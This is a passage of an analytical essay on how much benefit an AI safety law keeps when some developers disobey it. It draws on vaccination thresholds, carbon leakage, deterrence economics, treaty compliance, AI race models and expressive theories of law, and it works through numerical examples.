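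Pollution is the standard case of combined effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so if ten identical factories must halve their emissions and nine do, the rule achieves nine-tenths of the planned reduction. The argument from approximate compliance relies on this straight-line relationship between compliance and benefit, but not all pollution follows it. A lake may absorb some fertiliser without visible harm, then fill with algae once the load passes a certain level.

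A vaccination rule achieves almost its full benefit well before everyone obeys it. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune, each case leads to R0 × (1 − v) new ones. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which happens when v is greater than 1 − 1/R0. For a disease with an R0 of 3, the threshold is two-thirds, so if more than two-thirds of people obey the rule, the disease cannot keep spreading, and getting the rest to obey adds little.

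The formula assumes that the vaccine always works and that people mix at random. If it works in only 90 per cent of those who take it, 74 per cent of the population must take it. How many people can refuse also depends on the disease. Estimates of R0 for measles usually run from 12 to 18, which puts the threshold between 92 and 94 per cent. Barrett's single best effort is the other extreme. If one country can deflect an asteroid, everyone is safe, even if no other country does anything.

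In a weakest-link problem, one breach causes the whole harm. Suppose ten villages must each maintain a stretch of river embankment. If one fails to, the river comes through the gap and floods them all. Barrett's example is the eradication of smallpox, which required every country to stop transmission. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and as long as the disease survived anywhere, other countries had a reason to keep vaccinating. In most real cases, though, there is some benefit before the last party obeys. A country that controlled smallpox at home saved lives even before the disease was eradicated worldwide.

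The same differences arise when everyone obeys most of a rule. Hammerton and Patra imagine a saver with only $900 whose adviser recommends paying $1,000 into a pension because the government will add to it. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, paying in $900 is the best choice available. If it adds a lump sum only to contributions of at least $1,000, a saver who pays in $900 gets no government money and would have done better to keep the $900. A safety rule can work either way, depending on what a developer would have found in the tests it skips.

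Assuming that benefit falls in proportion to compliance therefore underestimates how much benefit survives partial compliance with vaccination rules, and overestimates it for embankment rules. A legislator who knows the compliance rate can't say how much good a rule will do without also knowing how its benefit varies with compliance.

### Five developers

In an invented example of a rare disaster, five AI developers each have a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a safety rule would reduce that to 0.5 per cent for any developer that obeys. The chances are independent, and one catastrophe is as bad as several. The risk to the public is therefore the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe, which is 1 minus the chance that all five avoid it.

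With no rule, the risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent a year. If all five obey, it is 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.5 per cent. If four obey, it is 1 − (0.995⁴ × 0.98), or 3.9 per cent. Full compliance removes about 7.1 percentage points of risk, and four-fifths compliance removes about 5.7, or about 79 per cent of the full benefit.

The benefit is nearly proportional to compliance, even though any one developer can cause the whole harm, as any one village can cause the flood. This is because each developer's chance of causing it is small, and small independent chances very nearly add up. If the chances are large, the example behaves like the embankment. Suppose a disobedient developer were 90 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe and an obedient one 5 per cent likely. If four of the five obeyed, the risk would fall from near certainty to only 92 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if all five obeyed.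 Four-fifths compliance would then keep about a tenth of the benefit.

A longer period has a similar effect. If the original figures hold for 30 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 95 per cent with no rule, 53 per cent if all five developers obey throughout and 70 per cent if only the same four do. Four-fifths compliance now keeps about 59 per cent of the benefit, compared with 79 per cent in a single year. The developer that never obeys could cause a catastrophe in any of the 30 years, and the others' care cannot undo it. A legislator who sees the rule as a way of getting through a few dangerous years should therefore worry less about one defector than a legislator who expects the danger to be permanent.

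These figures also depend on the assumption that the developers fail independently. If they all relied on the same faulty technique, their failures would tend to happen at the same time, and a rule that corrected the technique in four companies might do either more good or less than calculated here.

### Who disobeys

The five developers are identical, but real companies differ. Suppose instead that four are careful, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and one is reckless, with a 6 per cent chance. The total risk without a rule is almost the same as before, at 9.7 per cent, and obeying the rule still cuts a developer's risk by three-quarters. If one developer refuses to obey, compliance is 80 per cent. The rule then keeps 90 per cent of its benefit if that developer is careful, but only 38 per cent if it is the reckless one.

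There are reasons to expect the worse of these outcomes. The company furthest from the required standard has the most to change, so obeying costs it the most. Whatever made it careless about safety, such as a shortage of money or a belief that the dangers are imaginary, may also make it careless about the law. Careful companies may already do most of what the rule requires. In that case the rule would have high compliance but little effect, for the same reason that whaling quotas set at the existing catch did.

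But the least careful are not always the ones who disobey. A careful developer might ignore a reporting duty because it considers its own methods better, while a reckless one might be too large and closely watched to risk open defiance. The Welsh speed limit is mildly encouraging because many of the fastest drivers evidently slowed down, even if few slowed enough to comply.

A rule's benefit can depend as much on where people disobey it as on who disobeys. Parents who refuse vaccines often live near others who refuse them, so a country whose vaccination rate is above the measles threshold can contain a school far below it, and an outbreak can spread there despite the high national rate. AI developers might cluster in the same way if one country declined to apply a rule that the others enforced.

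A forecast that "some will cheat" is therefore too vague to count for or against the bill. If parliament can predict which developers would evade the rule and roughly how dangerous their work is, it can estimate how much of the benefit would be lost. If it can't, it should consider whether the rule would still be worth adopting if the most dangerous companies were the ones evading it.

### When disobedience makes things worse

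So far the disobedient developer has carried on as it would have done without the rule. It may not. Safety tests cost money and take time, so the companies that run them may charge more or release their models later, and some of their customers may move to the company that skips the tests. This is displacement, the movement of an activity and its risk from those who obey a rule to those who do not. (It is also unfair to the companies that obey, which is a separate objection.)

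In the earlier example, four of five identical developers obey the rule. If the fifth gains business from the others, uses the money to train more powerful models in a hurry, and raises its yearly risk from 2 to 6 per cent, the total risk becomes 1 − (0.995⁴ × 0.94), or 7.9 per cent. That is still below the 9.6 per cent that the public would face with no rule, but only about 24 per cent of the rule's benefit is left. If the fifth developer's risk rises above about 7.8 per cent, the total is higher than it would have been without the rule. The premise that disobedience leaves nobody worse off than no rule is then false.

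Economists have studied the size of displacement most closely in climate policy, where they call it carbon leakage. When one country taxes emissions, steel or cement production may move to a country that does not. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the reduction at home. At a rate of 14 per cent, emissions abroad rise by 14 tonnes for every 100 tonnes the country cuts. Above 100 per cent, the policy would increase world emissions.

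Most estimates are far below that. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combines 310 model predictions from 25 studies. Without any measure to protect domestic producers, predicted leakage rates typically ranged from 5 to 25 per cent, with a mean of 14. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) examines actual trade after the European Union began requiring industrial firms to hold permits for their emissions, and finds no evidence that the scheme caused leakage.

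That result shows that a mild rule displaced little, but it is weaker evidence about a strict one. During the years studied, permits were fairly cheap and manufacturers received many of them free, partly to prevent leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, did find that accepting emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol increased the carbon contained in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8 per cent, and made those imports about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive. These increases suggest that some of the emissions moved, but they are not a leakage rate and can't be compared directly with the 14 per cent.

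In the five-developer example, obedience by four developers removes 1.5 percentage points of risk from each, or 6 points in all. If the fifth developer's risk rises by 4 points, the leakage rate is about 67 per cent. If the leakage rate were instead 14 per cent, the average for carbon, the fifth developer's risk would rise only to about 2.8 per cent, and the rule would keep about 68 per cent of its benefit. Displacement on the scale that climate economists usually predict would thus weaken the rule but leave most of its benefit.

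It is uncertain whether AI would behave like steel. A steelworks is expensive to move, whereas many of an AI developer's customers can switch supplier by cancelling a subscription. Displaced risk can also grow faster than displaced business, because work becomes more dangerous when it moves from a careful laboratory to a careless one, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it. On the other hand, extra customers do not in themselves make a catastrophe more likely. The fifth developer's risk triples only if it takes less care or uses its new income to build more dangerous models, and it might lack the chips or staff to build them.

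Spillovers can also be beneficial. When police or shopkeepers make crime harder in one place, offenders may move somewhere nearby. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They found displacement in 26 per cent of the observations they examined, and the opposite, a fall in crime in nearby places that the measure did not cover, in 27 per cent. A safety rule could likewise lead companies that never agreed to it to act more safely, for example if the developers that obey it publish cheap testing methods and the others adopt them.

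Lawmakers can reduce displacement by widening a rule's scope. A country that taxes the carbon in its imports as well as in its own products removes much of the advantage of producing elsewhere. In Branger and Quirion's analysis, such charges on imports cut the mean leakage rate from 14 to 6 per cent. The European Union began to apply one in 2026. The equivalent for AI is a rule that covers every model sold in a country, wherever its developer trained it. Such a rule does not constrain developers willing to give up that market, or address risks that arise before a model goes on sale.

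## How strict to make a rule and how far enforcement can raise compliance

Lawmakers who expect evasion can change how strict a rule is as well as whom it covers. A milder rule costs firms less, so more of them will obey it, but each firm that obeys reduces its harm by less. Suppose a strict rule would cut the harm a firm does by 80 per cent, and half of firms would obey it. A mild rule would cut the harm by 30 per cent, and 95 per cent would obey it. If all firms are alike and those that disobey change nothing, the strict rule removes 40 per cent of the total harm and the mild one 28.5 per cent. The strict rule removes more harm as long as more than about 36 per cent of firms obey it.

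Parliament could also require a cut between 30 and 80 per cent. If compliance falls steadily from 95 to 50 per cent over that range, a required cut of about 68 per cent removes the most harm. About 61 per cent of firms would obey the rule, and total harm would fall by just over 41 per cent. A legislator who cared only about reducing harm would therefore choose this rule, even though nearly four in ten firms would break it.

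As with the five developers, the result depends on who breaks the rule. If the half of firms that would break the strict rule cause 80 per cent of the harm, and the 5 per cent that would break even the mild rule cause 30 per cent, the strict rule removes only 16 per cent of the total harm. The mild rule removes 21 per cent and is the better choice. These figures also hold only if every firm either obeys fully or does nothing. Some firms will get part of the way to a strict standard, as many Welsh drivers did, while others will decide they cannot meet it and stop trying.

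### What a high compliance rate proves

Treaty scholars have argued for decades about how much disobedience a demanding rule can withstand. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) held that compliance with a treaty need only be "acceptable" given the interests the treaty protects, not strict. They compared treaties to American interstate highways, where the authorities tried to keep speeding within bounds rather than end it. Average speeds were perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and the police seldom pursued anyone within that margin.

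How much disobedience is acceptable depends on what it threatens. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only at the edge of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the Mongolian border, pointing across Siberia. The United States protested for years and linked the dispute to future arms agreements, but it never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The violation was flagrant, but it did not threaten the central bargain that neither side would deploy a national missile defence.

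A lawful act can threaten a regime more than some violations do. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory. Any country could opt out by entering a reservation, but a reservation by Japan, a major importer, would have left little of the ban. The United States and several European governments pressed Japan until it agreed to join. Chayes and Chayes suggest that treaties have something like a critical mass. Most members will keep complying while a few defect, but the regime may collapse once defection passes a certain level or a major member leaves.

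They also thought that most breaches were not deliberate, and that governments usually break treaties because the wording is ambiguous, because they lack the money or staff to comply, or because changes take time. They therefore favoured clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical help and more openness about what each government was doing, with coercion kept for egregious cases.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to sign, so states may keep their treaties without any threat of punishment because they sign only those that require little of them. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and in a district that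 made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

Several prominent treaties fit this suspicion. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building, and the second left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the early reduction in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. (They later tightened the protocol a great deal, so its modest beginning is not a verdict on the whole treaty.)

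Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to explain why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent. As a treaty requires larger cuts, both countries gain more, but the gain from cheating grows faster. The only punishment is a return to high tariffs, which deters cheating only if the resulting loss is at least as large as the gain from cheating. With the figures they chose, the threat of two periods of high tariffs can sustain a 5 per cent cut, and even a threat to abandon the treaty for ever can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

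The history of trade policy fits the model. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization, whose members made deeper commitments, authorises retaliation unless its members unanimously object. Fisheries agreements with weak enforcement did badly because governments saw little point in making their own crews obey limits that other countries' crews would ignore.

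Arms control treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s are counterexamples, because they eliminated whole classes of missile and made large cuts in other forces without providing for punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that these agreements look deep, but reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so no one knows what each side would have done without them. That reply is weaker for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, when few people expected the collapse.

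Both sides of the dispute cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea with its ballast water. Nobody could easily measure what a captain released in mid-ocean, and discharges ranged from three times the legal limit to thirty times or more. In 1978 the regulators instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that the oil and water never mixed. This cost shipowners more than the old rule, yet nearly all complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily check for the tanks, while Downs and colleagues stress that a port could detain a ship without them, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

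These explanations support each other, since officials could use the penalty only because they could see the breach. The case also shows that regulators don't always have to trade strictness for compliance, because changing what they required got them better compliance with a more expensive rule. A parliament regulating AI might likewise find it easier to check whether a developer used a particular procedure than whether it kept risk below a certain level. But no safety test prevents a catastrophe as reliably as physically separate tanks keep oil out of ballast water.

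The objection to reading much into high compliance is persuasive for parliament, because firms that obey easy rules may not obey hard ones. But it doesn't justify choosing easy rules or assuming that only punishment can make hard ones work. Downs and colleagues themselves write that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They complain that policymakers know little about how to bring about such changes and rather more about how to punish.

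### How many people a moral code should assume will accept it

Moral philosophers have a version of this problem. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, so they have to say what share of people counts as "general". Ridge (2006), in *Introducing Variable-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, presents the choice as a dilemma in which requiring everyone to accept the code makes the theory utopian, while any lower share looks arbitrary.

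The philosopher Brad Hooker defines the ideal code as the one with the greatest expected value if 90 per cent of people in each new generation make it part of their conscience. A code designed for universal acceptance might contain no rules about punishing or resisting wrongdoers, because so few people would do wrong. Assuming that a tenth of people reject the code provides a reason to include such rules. But there is no obvious reason to choose 90 per cent over 85 or 95, and a code that does well at 90 might do terribly at 80.

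Ridge instead judges each code by its average value across all levels of acceptance, from nobody to everybody. Suppose code A is worth 90 when nine-tenths of people accept it but averages only 30 over the whole range, because it does harm when few accept it. Code B is worth 70 at nine-tenths and averages 50. Hooker's test favours A and Ridge's favours B. Ridge avoids having to pick one level of acceptance, but he gives levels that will never occur the same weight as likely ones. If 95 per cent of people would accept either code, it is hard to see why the harm A would do at 5 per cent should count against it.

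Other versions have similar problems. *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* describes several rivals, including a "top rate" theory that returns to 100 per cent acceptance. In *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, Smith (2010) proposes comparing codes at whatever level of acceptance suits each best, though this could favour a code whose best level could not be achieved. She then argues that her own version, Hooker's and Ridge's all fail. Another approach weights each level of acceptance by how likely it is.

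Weighting by likelihood suits a legislature well because it is choosing one law for a particular group of firms and can forecast how each draft would fare, whereas a moral theory may need one standard for all codes. Parliament should not assume the same compliance rate for every draft. At a fixed 90 per cent, the strict rule from the opening example would remove 72 per cent of the harm and the mild one 27 per cent. This overstates the strict rule's advantage, because fewer firms would obey it. Hooker partly allows for this by counting the burden of teaching people a demanding code. For a parliament, the equivalent is the cost of enforcement.

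### What deters a firm that calculates

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of that cost in his 1968 article "Crime and Punishment". He assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain by it. If p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish a breach, F is the penalty and g is the gain from the breach, a firm that cares only about its average return obeys when

p × F > g.

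A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million under the EU's AI Act, which caps fines for most breaches by makers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of turnover. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the expected fine is €60 million, which deters only breaches that would earn the developer less than that. If skipping a set of tests let the developer release a model three months early, and the model earned €100 million a month, the developer would gain €300 million. The regulator would then need a 50 per cent chance of catching the breach to deter it.

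Doubling the fine deters such a firm as much as doubling the chance of detection, and it costs the state far less. Becker's theory therefore seems to imply that inspections should be rare and penalties enormous. But courts resist penalties out of proportion to the offence, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If every breach brings the same ruinous fine, a firm that has already committed a small breach has less reason to avoid a large one. A fine imposed after a catastrophe may also fail to deter a firm that expects the catastrophe to put it out of business anyway.

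Becker argued that the state should spend more on enforcement until the last euro spent prevents only a euro's worth of harm, which usually leaves some people disobeying. Chayes and Chayes accept the logic but doubt that anyone could apply it to treaties, because nobody can estimate the quantities involved. They conclude that the level of enforcement is a political choice, and that legislatures often pass strict rules and then weaken them by failing to enforce them. The same difficulty affects AI, where estimates of the harm prevented vary enormously. The inequality is still useful, because a regulator can estimate a firm's gain from a breach even if it cannot estimate the harm to the public.

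### The Harrington paradox and targeted inspection

If compliance depended only on Becker's condition, many environmental laws would have failed. In a 1988 article on American pollution control, the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that regulators rarely inspected most factories and seldom penalized the violations they found, yet officials believed that factories complied most of the time. Economists call this combination the Harrington paradox.

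Harrington showed that a regulator with weak penalties can get more compliance by treating firms according to their record. The regulator divides firms into an ordinary group, which it seldom inspects, and a target group, which it inspects often. A firm in the ordinary group that is caught breaking the rule moves to the target group. A firm in the target group that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back.

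An invented example shows how this works. Compliance costs a firm €5 million a year, and the largest fine the law allows is €10 million. The regulator inspects 5 per cent of the ordinary group each year and 40 per cent of the target group, and it releases one in eight of the target firms that pass. A firm then has three main options:

- It can always comply, which costs €5 million a year.
- It can always break the rule. Sooner or later an inspector catches it, and it stays in the target group for good, where its expected fines are €4 million a year.
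- It can break the rule while in the ordinary group and comply while in the target group. Each year it has a 5 per cent chance of moving in either direction, so over time it spends half its years in each group. Its average cost is half of €0.5 million in expected fines plus half of €5 million in compliance costs, or €2.75 million a year.

The last option is cheapest, so half of the firms are complying at any time. Each of them spends €5 million a year to avoid an expected fine of €4 million, because a clean inspection may return it to the ordinary group, where its costs would be lower. With 100 such firms, the regulator carries out an average of 22.5 inspections a year. If it spread those inspections evenly, each firm would face an expected fine of €2.25 million and none would comply.

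Targeting alone doesn't explain near-full compliance in the model, because firms in the ordinary group still break the rule unless compliance is cheap for them. The example also assumes that firms care about their average costs over many years. A firm that expects to go bankrupt, or to win a decisive lead over its rivals, within a year has little reason to work its way off a watch list.

Later research casts doubt on the paradox. In 2006 the economists Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle examined Norwegian pollution records and found many minor breaches but few serious ones. The authorities met serious breaches with credible threats of heavy sanctions, so firms were behaving much as Becker would predict. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied American pulp and paper mills and reported in 2005 that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year.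 Most of the improvement came from mills that the regulator had not fined, apparently because their managers had noticed the fine. A few penalties can therefore deter violations at many firms.

Escalation seems to matter a good deal. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) modelled how American factories respond to air-pollution enforcement, which imposes higher fines and closer scrutiny on repeat offenders. They estimated that if regulators fined all violators alike but collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent. That figure comes from a model fitted to data, not an experiment, but it supports Harrington's central idea even if the original puzzle was partly an illusion.

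Harrington's scheme saves the most inspection effort when a regulator has too many firms to watch. A regulator of five AI developers could inspect all of them often, so it would gain less by rationing its inspections than by making the consequences of a bad record severe. Targeting also responds only after a firm has broken a rule, which is too late if that breach causes a catastrophe.

### Starting gently and escalating

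In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite justified escalation on other grounds. They thought firms break rules for different reasons. Some are incompetent or have misunderstood the law, some would obey out of duty if officials treated them with respect, and some obey only when it pays. A regulator that punishes everyone wastes money and makes willing firms hostile, but one that only persuades lets calculating firms exploit it.

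Their answer is an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with advice and persuasion, and most cases end there. If the firm doesn't respond, the regulator issues a warning, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and finally withdraws it. When the firm begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. The severe penalties at the top make the mild measures at the bottom more effective, because a firm that ignores advice knows what may come next.

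The pyramid works only if companies believe the regulator would use the penalty at the top. If thousands of hospitals and businesses rely on a developer's models, the developer's managers may doubt that any government would withdraw its licence. A regulator might do better with a penalty it would use, such as delaying the developer's next release, much as ports detained tankers. Beginning with persuasion is also risky where the first breach could cause irreparable harm. A regulator could reasonably start with advice when a report arrives late, and much higher up the pyramid when a developer conceals a dangerous test result.

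Evidence that the approach works is thin. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker studied businesses that Australia's competition authority had investigated, and reported in 2009 that officials seldom escalated and relented as the theory recommends. They found a little evidence that firms behaved better when officials followed the theory.

### Firms that would obey if their rivals did

Deterrence theory models each firm's decision separately, but the gain from a breach often depends on what other firms do. For example, two developers might be deciding whether to run a costly set of safety tests. If both run them, each earns 10. If only one does, it loses customers and earns 2, while the other earns 8. If neither does, each earns 5 because the public trusts neither.

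A developer does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. Testing yields 10 rather than 8 if the rival tests, and skipping the tests yields 5 rather than 2 if the rival skips them. Economists call this an assurance problem. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both firms test and one in which neither does. Both firms prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second because neither wants to test alone. With these figures, a developer will test only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to test.

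An institution can move the firms from the bad outcome to the good one in several ways. It can inspect both and publish the results, so that each has reason to trust the other. It can make a duty take effect only once enough firms have accepted it, as many treaties do with states. It can also fine firms that skip the tests. With an expected fine of 2, a firm needs to be only 20 per cent confident that its rival will test, rather than 60 per cent, before testing is worthwhile. An expected fine of more than 3 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. Once both firms are testing and expect each other to continue, the regulator could relax the fines and neither would want to stop.

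If the only firm to skip the tests earned 12 instead of 8, each firm would earn more by skipping, whatever its rival did, although both would still be better off if both tested than if both skipped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the fines would have to continue, because firms would cheat again as soon as enforcement stopped.

It therefore matters which situation AI developers are in. A company's statement that it would slow down if others did is weak evidence, because a company can say this without meaning it. Accepting inspections whose results rivals can see is better evidence, because it makes it harder for the company to cheat.

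### Models of an AI race

Researchers have studied when competition between developers takes one form or the other. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two firms racing for a large prize. In each round, a firm works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs slightly more and moves at speed 1, while unsafe work moves at a higher speed, s. The first firm to finish wins the prize, and the firms share it if they finish together. If unsafe work causes a disaster, the firm responsible loses everything it has gained.

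The table below shows what the model's payoffs imply when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, ignoring the small running costs. Payoffs are scaled so that two safe firms earn 50 each. A safe firm facing an unsafe rival earns roughly nothing because it loses the race.

| Chance that unsafe work ends in disaster | Each firm's payoff if both are unsafe | Payoff of an unsafe firm facing a safe rival | Result |
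|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 120 | Both firms do better by being unsafe |
| 50% | 37.5 | 75 | Both would do better safe, but each gains by being unsafe |
| 70% | 22.5 | 45 | Each does best by copying the other |
| 90% | 7.5 | 15 | Each does best by copying the other, and safety is the easier outcome to reach |

When the risk is low, two unsafe firms earn more than two safe ones because they finish sooner. At 50 per cent risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 67 per cent, it becomes an assurance problem, because a firm with a safe rival no longer gains by cutting corners.

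When the chance of disaster is 70 per cent, a firm that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects 25 from working safely and about 34 from working unsafely. At 90 per cent, it still expects 25 from working safely but only about 11 from working unsafely. Han and colleagues use this comparison to divide races into three zones. If the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe work spreads and the firms are jointly better off for it. If it is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe work spreads without regulation. In between, unsafe work spreads even though the firms would jointly prefer safety. Regulation is needed only in this middle zone, which runs from 33 to 78 per cent when s is 1.5.

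Regulators may not know which zone they are in. If they punish all unsafe work and the risk turns out to be low, they suppress work that is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let firms choose whether to promise safe work before the race. The promise binds only if both firms make it, and a rival or an outside institution can punish only a firm that breaks a binding promise. Punishment slows the offender, and a rival that punishes also loses some speed.

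The researchers simulated 100 firms that copy whichever strategies earn the most. At low risk, most firms worked fast and made no promise to work safely. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful firms made the promise, worked safely with others that made it, and punished those that broke it. At higher risks, firms worked safely even without promising. Voluntary promises produced more safety than punishing all unsafe work in much of the middle zone, and they suppressed less of the fast work at low risk.

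Promises work in the model because firms that make them work safely only if their rival promises too. A firm that refuses therefore can't win the prize by racing against a careful opponent, and it earns less than two firms that promise each other safety. When punishing a rival also hurt the firm imposing the punishment, some firms promised and then cheated, so the scheme still depends on someone being able to detect and penalise broken promises.

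The warning about over-regulation depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster wipes out the unsafe firm's own gains but harms nobody else. At a 20 per cent risk, two unsafe firms together earn 20 more than two safe ones. If the expected harm to outsiders were more than 20, society would want safety even at this level of risk, and letting firms opt out would be a mistake. The model therefore omits the greatest fear about frontier AI, which is harm to people outside the company. It also assumes that firms learn by gradual imitation over many races, whereas a few real developers may have one race and no chance to learn from disasters.

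Later models add regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators who adapt to one another. In this model, developers make trustworthy systems only if regulators have an incentive to do their work well. Governments can create that incentive by rewarding effective regulators, or users can create it by withholding trust when regulation is poor, provided that regulating does not cost too much.

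*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) studies auditors whose quality the government cannot observe directly. Paying auditors mainly for the violations they catch can fail, because developers who face good auditors behave well, which leaves the auditors nothing to catch and little reason to invest in better methods. In the model, it works better to pay auditors regularly and withhold payment when evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. Both papers describe how incentives could work under their assumptions and do not measure how real developers behave. They nonetheless identify a mistake parliament could make when estimating the chance of detection, which is to assume that inspectors will always do their best.

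### Whether automation makes strict rules easier to obey

The discussion so far has treated the cost of compliance as fixed. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to lower it. AI could search other models for weaknesses, run safety evaluations, write reports and track changes in the law. Some costs would remain, because certain tests need people, guarding a data centre is physical work, and software can't shorten the wait when a rule makes a developer hold back its most advanced models for six months before distributing them.

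They propose that some laws should contain an "automatability trigger", so that a duty begins only once software can carry it out cheaply. Their example is a ban on exporting models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would take effect a month after an official found that an automated test could identify such models with error rates of at most 1 per cent, for at most $10,000 per model. The trigger would protect small companies from expensive duties. They acknowledge that models could acquire this ability before anyone has automated the test for it, in which case the ban would not be in force when it was needed.

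O'Keefe and Frazier write about cost and do not predict how many firms would obey, but Becker's inequality gives a partial answer. The €20 billion developer with a 10 per cent chance of detection would break a rule to save €100 million. If automation cut that saving to €40 million, the expected fine of €60 million would deter it. Regulators could also automate their checks, and if that raised the chance of detection to 30 per cent, the expected fine would deter breaches worth up to €180 million.

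The race model suggests that time is a bigger obstacle to safe work than money. In the simulations by Han and colleagues, safe work costs a tiny amount compared with the prize, and firms cut corners because doing so is faster. Automation would help more if it sped up safe work, but even a small remaining lead would win the whole prize. If unsafe work were only 1.1 times as fast as safe work, a firm with a safe rival would still gain by cutting corners whenever the chance of disaster was below about 55 per cent. The model probably overstates the temptation, because real markets seldom give everything to the first company.

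Compliance that costs less can also be worse. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest inspecting firms less often if they properly use approved compliance software, and withdrawing this benefit from any firm that gave the software misleading information. But the regulator would have to detect the deception, which is harder with fewer inspections. If all developers relied on the same program, a flaw in it would weaken every company's tests. Software that writes a convincing safety report in minutes also lowers the cost of reporting, whether or not anyone acts on the report.

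## The value of what a rule expresses, even when it is broken

Some supporters of the bill might admit that the regulator will prevent little harm and want it anyway. They could argue that a country with no rule against gambling with people's lives treats those lives as unimportant, and that passing one would correct this even if developers broke it. Their case rests on the rule's expressive value, which, if it exists, would remain even if every developer ignored the law. This differs from an expressive effect, which is a change in conduct that results from what a rule declares, such as developers testing more carefully because the law has made careless testing look shameful. Researchers can, at least in principle, measure such a change.

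The argument has four premises:

1. A public act, such as making a law, has a meaning that does not depend on what the lawmakers privately intend.
2. That meaning matters apart from its results.
3. Expecting people to disobey the law does not cancel its meaning.
4. The meaning can matter enough to justify building an institution.

### What gives a law its meaning

Anderson and Pildes (2000), in *Expressive Theories of Law*, defend the view that laws have public meanings. To express an attitude, on their account, is to manifest it in speech or action. People can express an attitude without having it, or without wanting anyone to notice it. A musician can play sad music while feeling cheerful, and a shoplifter's furtive glances express an intention she wants to hide. Similarly, a law that denies Black people the vote can express contempt for them even if the legislators who passed it felt none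 and only wanted to please white voters.

Everyday acts can also express something the person did not intend. A white man arriving at a hotel hands his car keys to the first Black man he sees, who is wearing a business suit and carrying a briefcase. He means no offence, but he has insulted the man by assuming he parks cars. The person affected doesn't have the final say on what an act expresses either. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a barrier that closed a white enclave in Memphis to through traffic, much of it Black drivers, although Black residents testified that it humiliated them. Anderson and Pildes do not say whether the court was right, but they agree that the testimony alone could not decide the matter.

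Even general opinion can be mistaken about what an act means. American businessmen used to compliment female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this respectful until feminists pointed out that it treated the women as decoration. Anderson and Pildes conclude that an interpretation must make sense of an act in light of a community's history and other practices, whether or not most people have noticed that meaning.

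Anderson and Pildes argue that a parliament can express attitudes even though its members vote for different reasons. They give the example of a street where every neighbour dislikes one resident. The neighbours agree that their association will ignore personal dislikes, and they invite him to its parties. The association treats him as a friend although no member feels friendly towards him. It can do so because its members have jointly committed themselves to count some considerations as reasons and exclude others. Legislators do much the same when they pass a law.

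This makes the first premise plausible, but it also means lawmakers can't decide for themselves what their law expresses. If a bill is titled as a safety measure but exempts the largest developers, anyone interpreting it has to consider both the title and the exemption. People will sometimes disagree about what the law expresses, as the residents and the judges did in Memphis.

### Whether the meaning matters apart from its results

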